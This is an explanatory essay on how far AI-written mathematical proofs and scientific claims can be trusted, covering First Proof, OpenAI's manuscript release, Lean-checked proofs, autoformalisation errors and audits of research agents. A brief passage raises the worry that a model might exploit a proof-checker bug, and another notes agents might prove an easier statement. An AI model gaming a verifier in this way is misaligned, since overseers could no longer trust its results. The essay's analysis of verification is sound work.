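On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians launched a challenge called First Proof by publishing ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) from their own research and giving the world about a week to prove them. The mathematicians had just proved the lemmas themselves and told nobody how, so they could come closer than a database can to guaranteeing that nobody else had solved them. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) compares the lemmas to problems that a professor might give a talented graduate student.

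The setters themselves tested some AI models on the ten problems. The models wrote a confident proof for every problem, and two of the proofs were correct. Despite the precautions, the problems were not entirely new. A proof nearly identical to the correct one for the ninth problem already existed. An archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, contained a sketch of the proof for the first problem, but the models still failed to fill in its gaps.

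OpenAI spent the week using an unreleased model to work on the problems. When the solutions came out, Pachocki said he and his colleagues believed that six of their ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Other mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Within a week, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) revised the number to at least five and reported that the proof for the second problem was wrong, with several others still under review. Google DeepMind also entered Aletheia, and a majority of assessors accepted six of its proofs.

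The rules forbade mathematical help from people. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they also picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Picking the best attempt can make a large difference. Suppose a model proves a certain kind of lemma in 30% of its attempts. Someone who has it try three times and can always recognise a correct proof will get one 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a user who asks once and can't recognise a correct proof.

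The proofs that reached the public in these early tests had passed through very different filters:

| | Who filtered the proofs | Put forward | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof setters' own trials | Nobody | 10 | 2 |
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | An AI checker | 200 graded | 63, of which 13 meaningful |
| OpenAI's First Proof entry | OpenAI staff, with expert feedback | 6 | At least 5 |

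The problems and models differ from row to row, so the filter doesn't explain the whole spread. But OpenAI's staff said they believed only six of their model's ten proofs, and choosing those six took a mathematician's judgement. Even then, one of the six was wrong. Howlett describes most of what outsiders sent in as "very convincing nonsense", which fits the view that models learn what convinces people. But experts soon questioned proofs that had looked credible at first, and they found errors quickly.

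The organisers tightened the rules for a second round that June. They wanted to test models that the public could use, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the terms. The organisers paid specialists to grade the answers over two days at Harvard. The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch, much as a journal accepts a paper "with minor revisions". Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten problems right, and the best system got six or seven. The scores are ranges because some proofs were borderline.

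The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, was built around the same ChatGPT model and could query other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck. Between them, the four entrants also solved six or seven problems, so the other three can have added at most one to the best system's total. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives a similar example from algebra, in which GPT-5.5 Pro wrote a wrong proof on its own. Rethlas, a system in which one part writes proofs and another criticises them, then produced a correct proof using GPT-5.5 in 44 minutes. However, Rethlas's developers chose that example, while First Proof's entrants could not choose their problems.

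Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A system that solves 40% of such lemmas on average would still solve six or more out of ten about one time in six. The increase from five correct proofs in February to six or seven in June may therefore be partly due to luck, although the June systems had less help from people.

In both rounds the setters knew the answers, so the graders could concentrate on whether the argument worked, and they had their own proof to compare it with. On an open question nobody has such a proof, and a mistaken argument may lead to a false conclusion.

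### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

When a model starts to solve open problems in bulk, expert checking becomes the bottleneck. In May 2026, nine mathematicians verified and explained just one result, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In August, OpenAI described its next batch as "a selection of ten results", but didn't say how many problems it had selected them from. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number of problems tried at about 4,000.

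That makes a solving rate of about 9%, if every result is right. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions, the rate is about 6%. Leech and colleagues call the achievement "insanely impressive" and say the results include 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

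They also point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The best model in Bloom's test solved 3%. These figures are compatible because a solving rate depends on the problems and the budget as well as the model. A developer could raise its rate by choosing easier problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000, a range that includes Bloom's limit of $300.

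Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and few of those are as quick to check as the Jacobian one. Most of the other results are general proofs, some of them very long.

Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the manuscripts came with a Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, estimates that around 45% have some Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems that the post counts as having Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had claimed only that the code accompanied the paper. On these figures, perhaps a third of the manuscripts have their main theorem in Lean, and even for those, someone has to confirm that the Lean statement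 means the same as the one in the paper.

Readers had to check the rest. OpenAI warned in its notes to the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Less than a day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. In mid-November, Xena still counted three withdrawals.

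Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is 0.4%, but that would be the error rate only if experts had read every paper closely. If specialists had worked through only 30 of them by then, three withdrawals would mean that one in ten of those was wrong. Further checking has already turned up more mistakes. An AI checker described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* found some in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

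Errors can also spread, as the sign error did, because some of the papers build on others. One paper is about whether any algorithm could tell, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. (The equation $y^2=x^3-2$ has one, since $5^2=3^3-2$.) The 62-page argument depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right, and so the theorem is proved, is about 86%. By contrast, the most celebrated result in the release, a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, has a Lean proof whose statement is nine lines long, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

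The remaining 3,600 or so problems have no published result. The model may have reported that it had no proof for some of them, and may have written confident proofs for others that OpenAI rejected. A mathematician using the model without OpenAI's filter would have had to deal with those rejected proofs. How often the model produced them matters more to such a user than whether the solving rate was 6% or 9%, but outsiders have little evidence about it. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and it had not released the model for outsiders to run themselves. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models to develop better tools for science.

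### Famous problems and human errors

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, so no company chose the list. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

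The Erdős results of the previous winter left open whether models mainly solve problems that people have neglected. This count is strong evidence that they don't, since the problems counted were those mathematicians had written about most. AI also didn't succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which are often easier to check. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

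The count of 32 resolved problems is less useful for judging whether a new AI-written proof is right, because it includes each famous problem once, when it is solved, and leaves out any wrong proofs that came before. The count is evidence of what models can achieve together with the people and programs that check their work, but it provides almost no evidence about how reliable an unchecked proof is.

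AI-written proofs also need to be compared with human ones, because published mathematics contains mistakes too. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, confirmed all five. One was in a paper he co-wrote in 2023, where a proof was wrong but the theorem still seems to hold. In some other cases, the AI found valid counterexamples to published theorems.

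If "a few dozen" means about 40, at least one paper in eight contained a mistake. The share could be higher, since the AI may have missed errors in the other papers. But the sample is small and far from random. Castillo-Ramirez picked papers of personal interest, and a colleague had already noticed the mistake in the 2023 paper.

It would be unfair to conclude from OpenAI's three withdrawals in 722 (0.4%) that human mathematicians, at one in eight, make errors about 30 times as often as the model. Castillo-Ramirez had every paper in the sample checked and counted repairable mistakes, whereas OpenAI's figure covers only errors serious enough for a withdrawal, in papers that may not have been read carefully. Adding the 14 revised manuscripts raises OpenAI's figure to 2.4%, but still leaves out any errors in papers that nobody has read.

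Specialists could settle this by checking a random sample of the manuscripts. If they checked 50 and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the collection had any. That would be a lot of work. First Proof's graders checked answers to ten lemmas in two days, but peer review of a typical proof takes six months or more, and OpenAI's paper on the Riemann hypothesis alone is 199 pages long.

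## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

A program can check a proof written in Lean, so nobody has to wait for specialists to read it. The idea behind such checks is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements in the list, A and "A implies the new statement". Anyone can check such a list line by line without understanding what it is about. But Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish a proof in this form. Ordinary proofs leave gaps for the reader to fill, and mistakes in those gaps can go unnoticed.

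Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define a whole number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. They then state the theorem that for all m and n, if m and n are even, so is m + n. The proof has to supply the right k for m + n. If m = a + a and n = b + b, then k = a + b works, because (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and earlier results. It would reject the proof if it used k = a instead. Most Lean files also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

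The kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, because confident prose has no effect on its checks. According to *From Solvers to Research*, acceptance establishes only that one particular formal statement follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results that the file uses. That statement may still differ from the theorem people had in mind.

### Unproved steps and extra axioms

An author who wants to leave a step for later can write "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean gives a warning, then carries on as if the step were proved. An author can also declare any statement an axiom. One line declaring the Riemann hypothesis an axiom is enough to "prove" it, and an axiom that 0 = 1 would make every statement provable, true or false.

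Some added axioms are acceptable, such as an established theorem that nobody has yet proved in Lean, but Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". A single Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any "sorry", so readers can find both problems quickly.

The ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 pass this inspection. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the main files contain no "sorry" and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The problems range from how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space to how hard it is to solve a lattice problem that matters for cryptography. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its own prices. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions, and the company takes responsibility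 for their correctness.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had presented the Jacobian counterexample, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When the real part of the complex number $s$ is greater than 1, this function is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots,$$

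and there is only one smooth way to extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which has far-reaching consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take about 34 years.

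*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the next day, certifies that the proof is correct. The formal statement came from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof. Volunteers put the statement into a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people ran the library through Lean without errors and all obtained the same exported proof, which several independent checkers then accepted.

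They used several checkers because the kernel is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries. Some people worried that a model asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner has not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run the proof through checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is sound, as most of mathematics does. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

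The volunteers ran these checks on the exported file, which contains only data, so no hidden code in the 17 million lines could interfere.

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, though it may be years before anyone can explain the proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

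Friedman is right that most people have to trust somebody else's check. Even experts may lack the equipment. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a much larger machine. But dozens of people checked the Riemann proof using several different programs, and any of them could have found a failure, whereas a long proof in prose often rests on the judgement of a few specialists. Friedman's own standard would also leave nearly everyone unable to say that the Riemann hypothesis is true, since hardly anyone will study a proof of that length.

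### Is the formal statement the one people meant?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but applies to all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since $0^3+0^3=0^3$, that version is false. Lean will compile it as a statement, but the kernel will never accept a proof of it.

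A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous, because the statement can then be proved. In 2025 someone asked the Lean forum to look at a project meant to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A reader found that the theorem named "RH" was mathematically trivial (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). It applied only to functions with a certain symmetry between $s$ and $1-s$. The zeta function lacks that symmetry, since it is 0 at −2 but about 1.2 at 3, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

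Proofs about software have the same weakness. Suppose a company proves that its sorting program always returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that statement too. The company would also have to prove that the output contains the same items as the input.

The best protection is a statement short enough for a person to read. The Riemann hypothesis was convenient in this respect because Mathlib already had the definitions, but it lacks them for many other theorems. By Xena's count, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions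 in an AI-written library, and Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

Buzzard's best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the library had defined one of the exceptional groups on the list wrongly, the real group would be missing, so the statement would be false and no proof could exist. But a proof could still exist if the library had defined "finite simple group" too narrowly, because the statement would then cover fewer groups and be easier to prove.

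A second proof by another route can also help. One of OpenAI's ten August results disproves a conjecture that Alain Connes made in 1982. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, and mathematicians can build a larger object, called a von Neumann algebra, from a suitable infinite group. Connes conjectured that, for groups of a particular kind, the algebra determines the group. OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many different groups of that kind that all have the same algebra. The same month, Zhou's *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) gave a separate counterexample in ordinary mathematical prose. A wrong definition of one of these objects in the Lean file would not have affected Zhou's argument. The reference site MathWorld treats OpenAI's groups as a valid counterexample and uses them to answer a related question.

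### Is the prose proof the one that Lean checked?

Most readers will never open the Lean file. They read the paper that comes with it, and may assume that Lean has checked what they are reading. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how this can go wrong with a theorem from school algebra:

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ \text{ is never negative when } x\ge -1.$$

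Researchers wrote a proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. The proof factorises the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and argues that neither factor is negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 but the factorised form gives −1. The second claim is also wrong, since $x-1$ is negative for every $x$ below 1. The researchers then asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model returned a proof that compiled, but it used the correct factorisation $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, in which neither factor is negative when $x\ge-1$. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong.

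Autoformalisation is the translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language by an AI system. The model usually starts from a formal statement and a prose proof, writes a Lean proof, and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the Lean proof with the prose proof. If the prose proof is wrong, the model can finish only by finding a different one. The procedure therefore often misses mistakes in papers, although it is good at establishing theorems.

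Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important case. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. The company says, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that its agents reached the result after about 88 hours and that the Lean version took another 17.

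One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function built from another function $F$, using the derivatives of $F$. The paper needs $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, while the closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$.

The paper's figure is easy to reconstruct. $F$ can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency $k$ in two dimensions. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency $k$ has a size of at most about $1/|k|^{m+4}$. Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies this by up to $|k|^m$, and the step itself multiplies it by up to about $|k|$, which leaves $1/|k|^3$. The number of waves with a frequency close to $r$ is roughly proportional to $r$, so the total is at most about

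$$\sum_r r\cdot\frac{1}{r^3}=\sum_r\frac{1}{r^2},$$

which is finite. The Lean proof uses waves that shrink like $1/|k|^4$ instead, and pays for this with an extra derivative.

This difference did not invalidate the theorem. The functions involved have derivatives of every order, so a fifth derivative always exists, and the complete Lean proof passed the check. A second estimate, about the effect of pressure, differs more. The Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument, which avoids a result that the paper cites from elsewhere.

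Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. But they argue that the Lean check doesn't guarantee the paper's own argument, which still needs ordinary peer review. AI may be able to help with that review. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two estimates, it described the mismatch in less than four minutes. However, they had told it where to look, and confirming the differences by hand was slow.

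The dispute makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether a fluid can behave this way, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another proof, because no machine has checked that estimate. It also matters to anyone who hopes to learn from the method. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists initiated a declaration that described solving problems as only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". A wrong explanation attached to a true theorem would work against that aim.

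### How often translations go wrong

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook takes a polynomial $p$ with whole-number coefficients and defines $N$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which the equation $p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$ has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets $r=1/(N+1)$ and states that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$.

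This seemingly trivial remark assumes that $N$ exists. For the equation $x_1+x_2-n=0$, no such $N$ exists, because $x_1=n$ and $x_2=0$ is a solution for every $n$. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes $r$ equal to 1, and Lean accepts that $(1+1)^2=1+2+1$.

To avoid the error, a translator must work out whether $N$ exists, and no program can do this for every polynomial. No general algorithm can even decide whether a single equation of this kind has a solution. If a device could always decide this, a program could use it to check the equations for $n=0,1,2$ and so on, and stop if it found one without a solution. But if every equation had a solution, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when there are at least nine unknowns $x_1,\dots,x_k$, no other method would always work either,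 even with such a device. They make the problem as hard as they like by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of $N$.

This worst-case result rules out a translator that gives a correct verdict on every possible text, but not one that sometimes reports that it can't tell. Few papers define a number whose existence depends on an undecidable equation, and a human translator would have no general method for such cases either. A careful translator could write "if N exists" into the formal statement, where readers would see it. The theorem doesn't establish how often current systems mistranslate ordinary mathematics, so people have to measure that.

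In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems). The company reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* reports that Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find one of these statements without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Another reader found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models.

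*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid such failures. One agent writes the formal statement and any new definitions, then compares them with the source to see whether the assumptions and the conclusion still match. Other agents start on the proof only after this review, and they can't change the main statement, so they can't make their task easier by proving something else. If they split a claim into smaller ones, Lean must first confirm that the smaller claims together imply the original.

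Chen and colleagues tested the system on 143 problems from theoretical computer science, using two Chinese models. Nearly all its formal statements compiled, but only about 57% to 62% were faithful to the source. General-purpose coding agents using the same models did much worse. These rates are for stating theorems, not for proving them, and the kernel cannot improve them because it has no access to the source.

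The system also completed three Lean proofs that OpenAI had left unfinished in its October collection. Chen and colleagues noticed that the agents sometimes departed from the written proof. In their example, a proof needs a number $C$ at least as large as each of two nonnegative numbers, $A$ and $B$. The written proof chooses the larger of the two, but the agent chooses $A+B+1$, which makes the later inequalities easier to handle in Lean.

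Chen and colleagues want agents to have this freedom because it can lead to simpler proofs. Bastounis and colleagues count such substitutions as mistranslations. The disagreement is about what the translation is for. Any valid proof will do for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an agent checking a paper has to follow the paper's argument, including its mistakes. Having a model translate the finished Lean proof back into prose doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody would have to check that translation too.

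## Are AI answers to open scientific questions borne out by results?

No software can check a claim about how a drug acts on the liver the way Lean's kernel checks a proof, so only an experiment can settle it. To measure how often models are right about such questions, researchers need experimental results that the models can't have read.

### Predicting results before they are known

One source of such results is research published after a model's training data ends. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each abstract comes in two versions, the original and one with a changed finding, and neuroscientists had to pick the real one. The researchers didn't put the question to the models in words. They calculated how improbable each version was according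 to the model. If a model gives the $N$ fragments of a text the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, the text's perplexity is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1p_2\cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and by this measure the models beat the neuroscientists. But picking one of two versions is much easier than predicting what an experiment will find. An edited sentence may also read slightly less naturally than the original, which would raise its perplexity regardless of the science.

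*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Its 405 questions, based on physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, each describe an experiment and ask for its outcome. About 40% are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a number or an explanation in words. The 15 models tested got between 14% and 26% right, while human experts working in their own subfields got about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions, with three or four options each, would earn 10% to 13% overall, so the weakest models did little better than guessing.

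The scores are low partly because experiments are hard to predict. Experts predicted about 5% of results correctly when they thought nobody could know the result without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was easy to predict. The models also did better on questions the experts considered predictable, but the models' own ratings of predictability did not track their accuracy. Newer models have since replaced the most recent ones tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and may do better.

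Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search so that the models couldn't look up the papers. But a model could have seen some of the results in training even if the papers were published after its cut-off date, because scientists often present results in talks and preprints long before the final paper. If a model remembered just 30 of the 405 results and correctly predicted 20% of the others, it would get 105 right, or 26%, and seem to outperform the experts without being any better at prediction.

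Results that don't exist yet can't have leaked into a model's training data. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) studied prediction in AI research, where new experiments are quick to run. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as recognising dog breeds. Half the changes were meant to improve the program's score and half to lower it. The researchers gave five models the code and the proposed change, had them predict the new score, and compared the predictions with the real scores.

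Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results ($R^2=0.49$). Under simple statistical assumptions, someone who always ran the idea it predicted would do best would get $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available. That would avoid many wasted experiments, but experiments would still be needed. All five models underestimated large changes, and their accuracy varied between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

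Opus 5.5's $R^2$ rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.49 at the highest. The other two strong models also improved, but the two weak ones didn't. This is some evidence for the truth-tracking view, since a persuasive argument can't change how a program scores. But developers already train models on checkable answers in programming, and the tasks came from old public competitions, so the models could have read a good deal about what tends to work on them.

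Forecasts of events in the wider world test a broader range of knowledge. The forecaster gives a probability $p$ that something will happen by a certain date, and the outcome $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common score, the Brier score, is the average of $(p-o)^2$ over many questions. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Language models tend to hedge towards 50% on yes-or-no questions, according to research that Bansal and colleagues cite. This can give a model a poor score even when it has good information. For events that happen 90% of the time, a forecaster who says 90% will average 0.09, while one who has the same information but says 60% will average 0.18.

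The drawback is that researchers have to wait for the results. They can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened but came after the model's training data ends, but then the answers can leak again. For instance, a model that can search the web may find an old article updated after the event.

### Auditing AI-written research

A scientific report makes dozens of claims, and some may be right while others are wrong. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In a typical run it reads 1,500 papers, writes 42,000 lines of code and produces three or four reports. To measure the reports' accuracy, they asked scientists to check 102 statements drawn from three reports. The scientists didn't get the code or papers behind each statement, so they had to repeat the analysis or search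 the literature themselves.

The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable in its interpretations, which are usually the reason for reading the report. A scientist can check the other parts by rerunning the code and looking up the papers. No program can supply a reward for interpretations during training, so the pattern fits the view that a model's reliability depends on how well its answers can be checked. With only 19 interpretations in the sample, though, the true share of accurate interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%.

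The audit may also somewhat overstate Kosmos's accuracy. Edison Scientific, the company that makes Kosmos, picked the three reports as representative. If a scientist couldn't judge a statement because it was unclear, the company clarified it and asked again, which an ordinary reader can't do. Even if the 79% figure is right, a reader should expect about five of the roughly 25 claims in each line of argument to be wrong, without knowing which.

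The evaluators noticed that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong. Mitchener and colleagues think it often mistakes statistical significance for scientific importance. One of their examples shows how weak evidence can end up in a confident story. Kosmos was studying a genetic variant linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. It had predicted that the variant affects the binding of 12 proteins that switch genes on and off, so it searched several databases for signs that any of the 12 controls the five nearby genes. The match for one protein, ATF3, had a p-value of 0.042, meaning that chance alone would produce a match at least that strong about 4% of the time. A match in another database had a p-value of 0.31.

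If none of the proteins matters, 12 independent tests have a $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%, chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Kosmos still included ATF3 in its proposed mechanism. Mitchener and colleagues later found independent evidence that SSR1, one of the five genes, affects diabetes, but that evidence doesn't bear on ATF3. The proposed mechanism could be wrong even if an audit confirmed every sentence about the database search.

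Such mistakes are harder to avoid because few failures are published. The developers of Robin, a predecessor of Kosmos, and Google's Co-Scientist want better access to negative and unpublished results, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Both systems were described in *Nature* in May 2026. If five laboratories test an idea and only the one that got a positive result publishes, a system that learns from the literature will find one success and no failures.

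### An answer that matched an unpublished discovery

Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Its best-known success concerns phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches only to certain bacteria. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can make heads but not tails, yet they have spread to many bacterial species.

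José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how cf-PICIs get into different bacteria. They found that cf-PICIs use tails from different phages, and that each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria. In 2024, before the team had published this, Penadés asked Google's Co-Scientist the same question. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the system returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the top one was the same as the team's. Penadés wondered if his computer had been compromised and wrote to Google, which told him the system hadn't seen his files.

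Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the team had kept the result secret because of a pending patent, and that the system received only the research question, the paper's introduction and its list of references. So the answer itself probably didn't leak, but Co-Scientist had access to much of what led to it, including the team's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

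Penadés doesn't dispute this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he says in Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, and he credits the system with combining them. Other AI systems that his team tried failed to find the answer, some even when given the paper that described it. If the question and references had made the answer obvious, those systems should have found it too. However, Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it overlooked the supposed limit to tails from the same cell, which was wrong. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper".

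The case is good evidence that a model can combine published findings into a true hypothesis that experts needed years to confirm. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because it covers only one question and Google had a strong incentive to publicise it.

Most of the other evidence on Co-Scientist's hypotheses measures how good they look. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, ran it on 203 research goals and found that its hypotheses were rated higher with more computing time. But the ratings came from the system's own tournament, in which AI agents compare hypotheses, so the hypotheses could have become truer, more plausible or both. For 11 of the goals, experts ranked proposals from four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is close to the 2.5 that each system would average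 if all four were equally good. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' opinions are not "objective ground truth".

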